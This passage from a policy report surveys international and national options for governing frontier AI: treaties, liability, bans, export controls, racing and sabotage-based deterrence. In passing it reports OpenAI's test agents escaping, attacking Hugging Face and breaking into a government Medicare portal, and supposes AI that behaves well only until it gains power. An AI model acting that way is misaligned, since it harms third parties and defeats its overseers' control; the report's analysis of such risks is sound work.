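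The declaration goes further than the September call in some ways, since companies signed it and it explicitly names loss of control as a risk to manage. But it drops the call for mandatory testing before release and replaces the proposed international institution with a possible "cooperation mechanism". The signatories were also unsure how much to say about verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's version, includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version leaves it out. Neither version sets out how to verify compliance.

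### What the United Nations and international law could add

Two days after the September call, Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council alongside Bengio and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. The Council can impose duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could also require states to report serious AI incidents, which would make one of the weakest promises made in Paris binding. But any permanent member can veto a resolution, and at the same meeting Kratsios opposed new global governance for AI.

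The UN's other main instrument is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI. The panel can warn governments, but it cannot set standards or inspect data centres. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in 2023 that he favoured an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The institution proposed in the September call would fall somewhere between the panel and such an agency.

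Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the executives' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Barack Obama. Such efforts need not start with a ban or even a new treaty. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A government that knew a company's AI agents were attacking foreign computers and did nothing might already be breaking this rule. However, a court would normally apply the rule after the harm had occurred, which, as with product liability, would be too late if the harm were extinction.

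Under a *framework convention*, states first accept general duties and regular meetings, then add specific limits in later agreements called protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not limit any chemicals, but states added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. A convention on AI could start with incident reports and common tests, leaving limits on development until states knew more about what to limit.

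### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, combines company pledges, national rules and diplomacy. Anthropic can take only one of the paper's three steps by itself.

That step is to use *embedded evaluators*, staff from an outside group such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, although banks do not choose their supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei wrote that by November it had begun working with evaluators. Vonk reports that the evaluators are allowed to publish their findings. Anthropic can remove sensitive security or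 commercial details, but it cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Vonk objects that Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, writes their contract and does the redacting.

Under *democratic coordination*, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would need to help, partly with the antitrust problem that Amodei and Sacks disagree about.

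Under *global coordination*, democracies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China. According to Vonk, Amodei has in mind measures ranging from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and considers the strongest version unlikely.

Amodei admits that this leaves a dilemma if China does not slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) sets out the argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. On this argument, if they slow down by more, those projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies had avoided and, if they survived them, put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

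This makes the plan depend on how far democracies are ahead of China. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety work. If the lead were eight months, coordination among democracies could provide at most that much time, and China would have to agree to the rest. Even if the lead were a year, a one-year slowdown without China would use up all of it.

Export controls could lengthen the US lead over China but make an agreement harder. In the essay that proposed a slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's commerce ministry condemned the essay. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. The United States and China have since agreed on an incident hotline,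 which Amodei welcomes. A hotline is much easier to agree on because neither side has to weaken its position.

The plan also depends on Amodei's belief that companies can build powerful AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is right that the belief matters a great deal, since people who reject it usually support a ban. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not specify what evidence would persuade it.

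### A treaty with a trigger

A *conditional treaty* would specify that evidence in advance. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed one in TIME in late 2024. The treaty's members, including at least the United States and China, would continue developing AI as before until it came too close to loss of control. Each would then halt any potentially unsafe training within its borders. The AI safety institutes that several governments have set up would decide the threshold. AI designed for a single task, such as finding new medicines, would be exempt.

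In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a similar but earlier scheme for companies. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model failed. Other developers would then pause related work, and all of them would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The treaty would rely on obligations between states instead of promises between competing companies.

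A conditional treaty has an advantage over a ban when governments disagree about the danger. In the two-state game, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent does better by racing, so it would refuse a ban. It might still sign a conditional treaty, because it would expect the trigger never to be met and so expect to give up little by signing. If tests later showed that a model was escaping control, that government might well raise its estimate above the 13 per cent threshold and come to favour mutual restraint. Governments that fear catastrophe and governments that doubt it could therefore sign the same treaty today, provided they agreed on what evidence should trigger it.

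They would probably find that harder as the threshold approached. The state with the most advanced model would have the most to lose from a halt and the strongest reason to insist that its model was safe. The Observatory chose the institutes because they are independent of the AI companies, but they still depend on the governments that fund them. Tests also miss things, and anyone who thinks that the first uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone could hardly accept tests that missed one dangerous model in ten.

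The Observatory would let a company continue with a general-purpose system if it could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year (one in 50,000), a threshold it takes from nuclear reactors. A developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure to demonstrate such a low rate from experience alone with 95 per cent confidence. Reactor engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers cannot yet do the same because they understand so little of what goes on inside their models.

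Once triggered, the treaty would work much like a ban. The ban that Bengio called for in 2025 is also conditional, so the two differ mainly in their default. The ban would forbid development towards superintelligence now, while the treaty would permit it until the institutes saw danger. The Observatory was comfortable with this in 2024 because it judged all existing AI to be far below the level at which people might lose control. That judgement at least needs to be re-examined after the attack on Hugging Face.

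### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

Critics of the Paris declaration doubt that such pledges change what companies do. CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped to organise the 2025 call for red lines, thinks the declaration is too weak, Stanciuc reports. The signatories did not agree on a level of risk at which they would all have to stop. A pledge made by sixteen companies in Seoul in May 2024 had the same gap, because each company chose its own limits. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did so, but several others missed the date.

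Karpf is suspicious of the companies' motives. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

There is some evidence that pledges can work. Anthropic started work with embedded evaluators within about two months of promising to, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. Amodei thinks that good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in it. But this is only the account of an executive with an interest in the answer, and a company can become more interested in a practice without adopting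 it. Pledges seem to work best for practices that a company can adopt alone and cheaply. They are least likely to work for a long and costly slowdown, which is what matters most if the risk is existential.

Some supporters of a ban also worry that a weak agreement uses up the political will for a strong one. Nuclear testing is a good example. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of radioactive fallout had driven much of the public opposition to testing, and the opposition faded once the explosions moved underground. Both superpowers tested more after the treaty than before it. States did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

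The usual reply is that arms control has always proceeded in stages. Moscow and Washington set up a hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the partial test ban that summer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. A 1987 treaty let each side inspect the other's missile bases. It is also unclear whether the partial ban displaced a better one. The negotiators had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree how many inspections to allow, so without the partial ban there may well have been no treaty.

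This reply is persuasive about feasibility but much less so about speed. The inspections came 24 years after the hotline, and the world's nuclear arsenals roughly doubled in that time. Under Amodei's warning about a dangerous swarm, governments have 6 to 12 months. The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent because it followed the Vienna Convention by only two years. When alarming evidence of an ozone hole over Antarctica arrived, governments already had a convention to build on and a commitment to keep negotiating.

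Even some people who want strict international limits accept a gradual start. The AI Futures Project has published an ambitious plan that puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that in practice it may be good to begin with domestic rules.

A weak first step is most useful if it produces information that makes the next one easier and commits the parties to further talks. The Paris declaration does fairly well on information, because comparable test results and incident reports would help governments agree on where the danger lies. But its signatories set no date for reviewing their promises or considering binding ones. The United Kingdom plans to seek global standards through the G20 in 2027, which could supply a date and would bring in the United States and China, both members.

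## The case that national law is enough

Global standards would take time to negotiate even if the G20 made good progress, and some people doubt that countries need them. Sacks thinks existing law already gives companies enough reason to be careful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would concentrate on making society harder to damage. The Future of Life Institute and some American and British legislators accept that AI poses an existential risk and want far stricter national laws. Many of them also want an international agreement, so they are arguing that national law should come first.

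### Existing law and company choice

Sacks replied to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* within about a day. Constantin reports that Sacks refused the companies an antitrust waiver and told them to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. His answer does not depend on the risk being real. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that the alarm was "becoming a panic". But any frontier company head who is alarmed can slow down without waiting for Congress.

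In August he called a proposed licensing agency a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to Fortune (2026). The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson that he says Anthropic's model Claude mostly wrote, argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of an audit and start-ups cannot, while liability grows with what a product does. This is a good reason to exempt small developers from audits, but a weaker one to exempt the largest, which are the most likely to build superintelligence.

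Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $50 billion on removing the risk, although the benefit to the world would be twenty times the cost. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the larger risk while they can still be sued. However, this would mean changing the law, so it does not support Sacks's view that existing law is enough.

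Constantin likens his preference for liability to Europe's choice. From 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove that its maker was negligent. The comparison only partly fits, because the EU also places duties on frontier developers before anyone is hurt. The new rules would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under them and OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible.

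Antitrust law is a real obstacle to agreements among the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Companies can more easily defend a common safety standard than a pact to develop more slowly. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, so they may not need Congress to suspend the law.

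The harder problem is that each company fears being overtaken. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. This is close to what Sacks told them to do, but it is still a proposal, and a company that doubts the danger has little reason to join.

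Sacks's advice is puzzling given his view of China. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". If that is right, a voluntary slowdown by the leading companies would reduce that lead about as much as a compulsory one. He could reply that a voluntary slowdown would leave the companies' rivals free to continue, but then it would do much less for safety.

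The events of 2026 also cast doubt on the idea that the government will stay out if there is no statute. Sacks warned Trump in May that even voluntary vetting of models would become licensing in practice, Fortune (2026) reports, citing Politico. Frazier, writing for the legal site Lawfare, calls the vetting provision "conspicuously hands-off", and Trump went on to sign an order with a voluntary framework. But by late June Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under President Joe Biden, was calling the administration's actions "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to The Next Web (2026). Khan called the process opaque and blamed the administration's earlier dismissal of the risks, which he said had left it without experts or preparation. Sacks's prediction therefore looks fairly accurate. But a statute could at least have set out which models officials may hold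 back and why, and the Civitas Institute argues that without one the president has no legal basis for such vetting.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, is less hostile to international cooperation. In the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he rejects a worldwide regulator as unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will give up a capability its adversaries are developing. He also warns that reducing one existential risk can create another, such as war. Yet he thinks treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses of AI. He would otherwise rely on *soft law* (informal norms and agreements) and on constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies.

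Soft law has worked for a dangerous technology before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines for the research it funded. No disaster followed, even though there was no treaty. But the biologists mostly worked in universities that depended on public grants, and little money was at stake. Frontier AI companies have far more to lose by waiting, so Asilomar is only a modest precedent for Thierer's approach.

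### Making society harder to damage

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust global control, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic intervention, not because they consider it trivial.

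Narayanan and Kapoor start by distinguishing three stages: inventing AI methods, making useful products from them, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for instance, needed decades to reorganise production around electric motors before the benefits appeared. People are slower still to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

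If adoption is slow, people have time to notice failures and decide how much authority to give AI systems. The harm a system can do depends on its power to act as well as its intelligence. An organisation can limit that power by giving software only the permissions it needs, monitoring what it does and installing automatic cut-offs. Proponents of this view also argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions as badly as the paper-clip machine would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

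They add that a model often has too little information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal passwords, and the text may look the same either way. The better defences are therefore where the output is used, such as filters that catch fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it.

They conclude from this that governments should prefer *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to *non-proliferation*, limiting who may build or hold powerful models. Non-proliferation gets harder to enforce as the cost of building a given capability falls. It also concentrates AI in a few companies, so a flaw in one widely used model could do damage in many places at once. Resilience measures such as stronger cyber-defences, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would be useful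 even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. This argument supports a good deal of national law, but little that restricts development.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the paper-clip machine is weakest against a system that behaves well while the stakes are low and differently once it has power, because its success at small tasks would be poor evidence of safety. Their argument about slow adoption also has a gap, since an AI company can use a new model internally as soon as it exists, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, and Salib writes that OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. The damage at Hugging Face was minimal, though, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect from a society that can absorb shocks.

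Resilience may also depend on some limits on access to AI models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release but let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. Those organisations could prepare only because attackers did not get the model at the same time.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with members of the AI Futures Project, both sides agree that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agree that alignment is unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"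 if progress continues for only another year or two. Resilience is probably the right priority if he is wrong by decades, but few of the defences would be ready if he is right.

### Strict laws for an existential risk

The Future of Life Institute does not want to wait for either forecast to come true. On 24 September, as the leaders' meetings at the UN continued, its president published four demands. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called on every country to:

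- require licences both before a company develops a system and before it releases it, with the company guaranteeing that the system is safe and controllable
- make AI companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
- halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that builds better AI
- exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from the national market.

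If every country did this, there would be little left for a treaty to add except inspection. If only some did, developers could move.

The halt would be the hardest of the four to write into law. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. In a loose sense, AI is already helping to build better AI, and a law would have to define how much help is too much. Amodei would instead require an outside body to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. He models the scheme on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. The government could block a model's release only if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and there would be safeguards against political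 favouritism.

Until then, Amodei had supported only transparency, because rules written too early might impose useless paperwork and miss the real dangers. His November proposal goes further than the June scheme, in which the power to block models covered only their release. He also wrote in June that AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need tougher rules.

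Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill they introduced in September would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of AI. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

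If such a ban covers only finished superintelligence, prosecutors can prove an offence only after someone has built what the law was meant to prevent. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill avoids this by also banning systems with listed "precursor" traits. As the title suggests, current models may already have those traits. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

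In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", which leaves the same problem of definition to the detailed text. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories wanted a "coalition of the willing", so they clearly did not expect a British ban to be enough.

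The government replied that the bill was not the right approach but that it was exploring other interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. It had not settled on an alternative by October. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but a backbench bill rarely becomes law without the government's support. Five days after that date, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described a debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the first of its kind.

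### How a large market exports its rules

The laws already in force are milder, but some of them affect developers far beyond their borders:

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those offering general-purpose models in the EU, with the strictest duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the European Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
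| California's SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the strictest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

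The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. Amodei describes the California and New York laws, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as transparency legislation. They make dangerous practices easier to see but do not require companies to hold a licence.

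The state laws also face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called for a single federal framework. By April 2026 the White House had published a legislative framework (Consumer Finance Monitor podcast, 2026). A federal law could either strengthen the state rules or replace them with weaker ones.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through trade the *Brussels effect*. A government sets a condition for selling in its market, and foreign companies comply because they want the customers. They often apply the rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. AI suits this mechanism in one respect. A company can filter a chatbot's answers differently in each country, but it trains the underlying model only once, so a rule on how to train or test the model tends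 to affect every user.

Even a short exclusion from a large market can hurt a developer. According to an analysis that the software developer Simon Willison published on his blog, developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell worldwide (Willison, 2026). The analysis was about American limits on releases, but a foreign ban would have a similar effect.

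Governments can use this leverage to export tests much more easily than bans. Suppose a market accounts for a fifth of a developer's expected profit. The developer will stay as long as complying costs less than that fifth, so it would accept tests that cost 1 per cent of its profit but not a halt that cost half. Companies do sometimes hold products back from a large market. In 2024 Meta said that it would withhold its new multimodal models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Several large markets acting together could get developers to accept a stricter rule, but that would be close to an international agreement.

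Control over market access gives a government no leverage over a military project, or over a company content with customers at home. It also gives little leverage over open-weight models, which people can download even if the developer does no business in their country. The EU Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. Requiring licences before development, as the Future of Life Institute demands, would close that gap, at least for companies that wanted European customers.

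Other governments can also use trade pressure to oppose a country's regulations. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies. Salib instead proposes using trade pressure to bring about a slowdown, with "trade throttling" to obtain a pacing deal with China.

### Whether one country should go first

Many critics object that a national halt would shift the work to developers in other countries. If the developers that stopped were the careful ones, the remaining risk might be nearly as large as before, as in the earlier example of five developers. It could even rise if researchers and investors moved to a careless rival.

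A halt by the leading country would still gain some time. If Sacks is right about the American lead, China would need six to nine months to reach the point where American developers had stopped, and perhaps longer if its developers had been learning from American models. A halt in a country further behind would gain much less. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work to California. Sobel's bill is therefore valuable mostly for its effect on other governments.

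Supporters reply that some country has to act first, and that treaties have often followed national decisions. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and states agreed on a convention banning them less than three years later. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. American producers came to support international limits partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict only them. A strict AI law could similarly give American companies a reason to want their foreign competitors restricted too.

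These precedents are a better argument for early national rules on testing than for a national halt. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers considered of little military use to a nuclear power, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes for the propellants in aerosol sprays. A halt to frontier AI would mean giving up far more. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, as Thierer's view of great powers would predict.

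A country could reduce the disadvantage of going first by making its law conditional on similar laws elsewhere. The EU tried this with climate policy, offering to raise its 2020 target for cutting emissions from 20 per cent to 30 if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never judged that they had, and the target stayed at 20. A conditional AI law would probably do better if each government preferred to regulate as long as the others did, but it would do little to persuade one that expected to gain by racing.

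## The case for keeping a national lead, and whether China would agree to limits

A government that expects to gain by racing may also believe that racing is the responsible choice. On this view, the safest course is for one country or alliance, usually the United States and its allies, to stay well ahead of China. A lead would give more time for safety work and keep the most powerful AI away from a dictatorship, whereas a treaty would restrain only the states that honored it.

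### How a lead could buy safety

The best-known version of the argument for keeping a national lead is in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and then make a decade of progress in a year or less. He argued that if a rival were only two months behind at that point, the leader would not have time to stop and check whether its next system was safe. With a lead of a year or two, it could use some of that time for extra work on alignment.

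Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would be too easy to break. A nuclear power that secretly adds ten warheads to an arsenal of thousands gains little, but a country that broke an AI treaty might need only months to reach superintelligence and a decisive military advantage. Each party would therefore be tempted to cheat for fear that the other was about to. Once it was clear that the United States would win, however, he wanted it to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits.

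Amodei took a similar position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, stay ahead militarily and share AI's benefits with countries that joined. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he told the newsletter ChinaTalk how a lead would help with safety. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them. Amodei added that a single law can bind all American companies, but no comparable authority governs both the United States and China.

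A lead also gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, who had early access to the AI model Mythos, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Chinese state hackers could have used it before others had patched their software. *2028* also warns that governments may hesitate to regulate if a rival is close behind.

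The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues gives the argument some support. In the model, a leader that can see its rivals becomes more careful as its lead grows, but real leaders may behave differently. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, less than two months after Amodei called for a slower pace. Fast development does not prove that a company is neglecting safety, but it suggests that even a leader who favours caution may not use much of its lead to improve safety.

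### An authoritarian winner

A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe even if AI stayed under human control. Anthropic's paper argues that the need for people to carry out surveillance and repression has always limited authoritarian rulers' reach, and that AI could remove this need. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that a country with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses in its data centres could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and so on. He suggests that an opponent three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

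Bauschard replies that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. A better model does not supply the minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers that an army of drones would need, and a government can be repressive at home without trying to rule other countries. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would let China dominate the world. They are weaker if superintelligence could quickly design new weapons and run the factories itself. Chinese citizens could also suffer permanent tyranny even if China never dominated other countries.

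The same technology could entrench a ruler in a democracy. Amodei accepts this, and proposes that the United States ban fully autonomous weapons at home and close the legal loophole that lets officials analyse bulk data bought from private companies. Without such protections, an American victory might still lead to dictatorship.

The Trump administration also wants to win, but for different reasons. It argued in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that winning is important. But Trump dismisses the existential threat, so his administration has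 little reason to use an American lead to reduce it. His argument for staying ahead does not support the claim that a lead would make anyone safer from loss of control.

### Export controls as a safety policy

A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so Amodei wants the United States to rely as far as possible on denying China advanced AI chips. Supporters of this approach see export controls as a safety policy as well as a trade restriction.

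US export controls on AI chips have had loopholes from the start. The October 2022 rules restricted only chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, with slower connections, and sold it to China until officials closed the gap in 2023. By then developers had found ways to train models despite the slower connections. Amodei told ChinaTalk that smugglers would always get some chips through, and cited an outside estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of various kinds. But he thought the controls could prevent purchases on the scale of a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

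Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The paper says Chinese developers stay close despite this by smuggling chips, by renting others in South-East Asian data centres, and by *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Renting gets around the export controls because they cover sales but not remote use. Anthropic thinks that closing these routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It has a commercial interest in saying so, since its Chinese competitors would suffer, but China's shortage of chips is real.

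Critics object that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, a view that Asia Times (2026) describes as the consensus among Chinese commentators. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls. Amodei concedes that China will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but expects the critical period to be over by 2030. The controls make sense on that timetable, but if powerful AI arrives much later, they may have helped create a stronger competitor.

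Trump has not followed Amodei's advice consistently. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a more powerful chip than it had previously been allowed to offer China, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A month later Amodei compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to *Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026).

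Wanting to keep a national lead is a poor reason to oppose safety tests and audits. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. A rule that slowed American developers by 2 per cent would set them back about a week a year, which a country with that advantage could easily absorb.

### If the winner cannot control the system

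A country gains nothing from leading in AI if its developers cannot control the system they build. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but treats it as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. Amodei can answer that he wants a lead because it would give researchers time to learn how to control the system.

This answer works only if alignment takes less time than the lead provides. Lifland doubts it will, and Yudkowsky and Soares think no realistic lead would be long enough.

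A large lead could also start a war. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the companies' work before the advantage became permanent. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less safe. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could cut off the supply that the American lead depends on.

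### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this fear could be a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it, and everyone might die if it didn't. Other states would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

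Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, each state threatens its rival's AI project instead of its rival's cities. A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as getting an insider to corrupt a training run. It could then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A state that expected such attacks would not try to rush to superintelligence.

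For the threat to work, each side must be able to detect a rival's dangerous project, judge how close it is to success and find out whether sabotage has stopped it. The paper argues that the largest projects are hard to hide, because satellites can spot huge data centres by their heat and spies can recruit informants among the many staff. It also recommends that states build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and tell one another which projects would provoke an attack.

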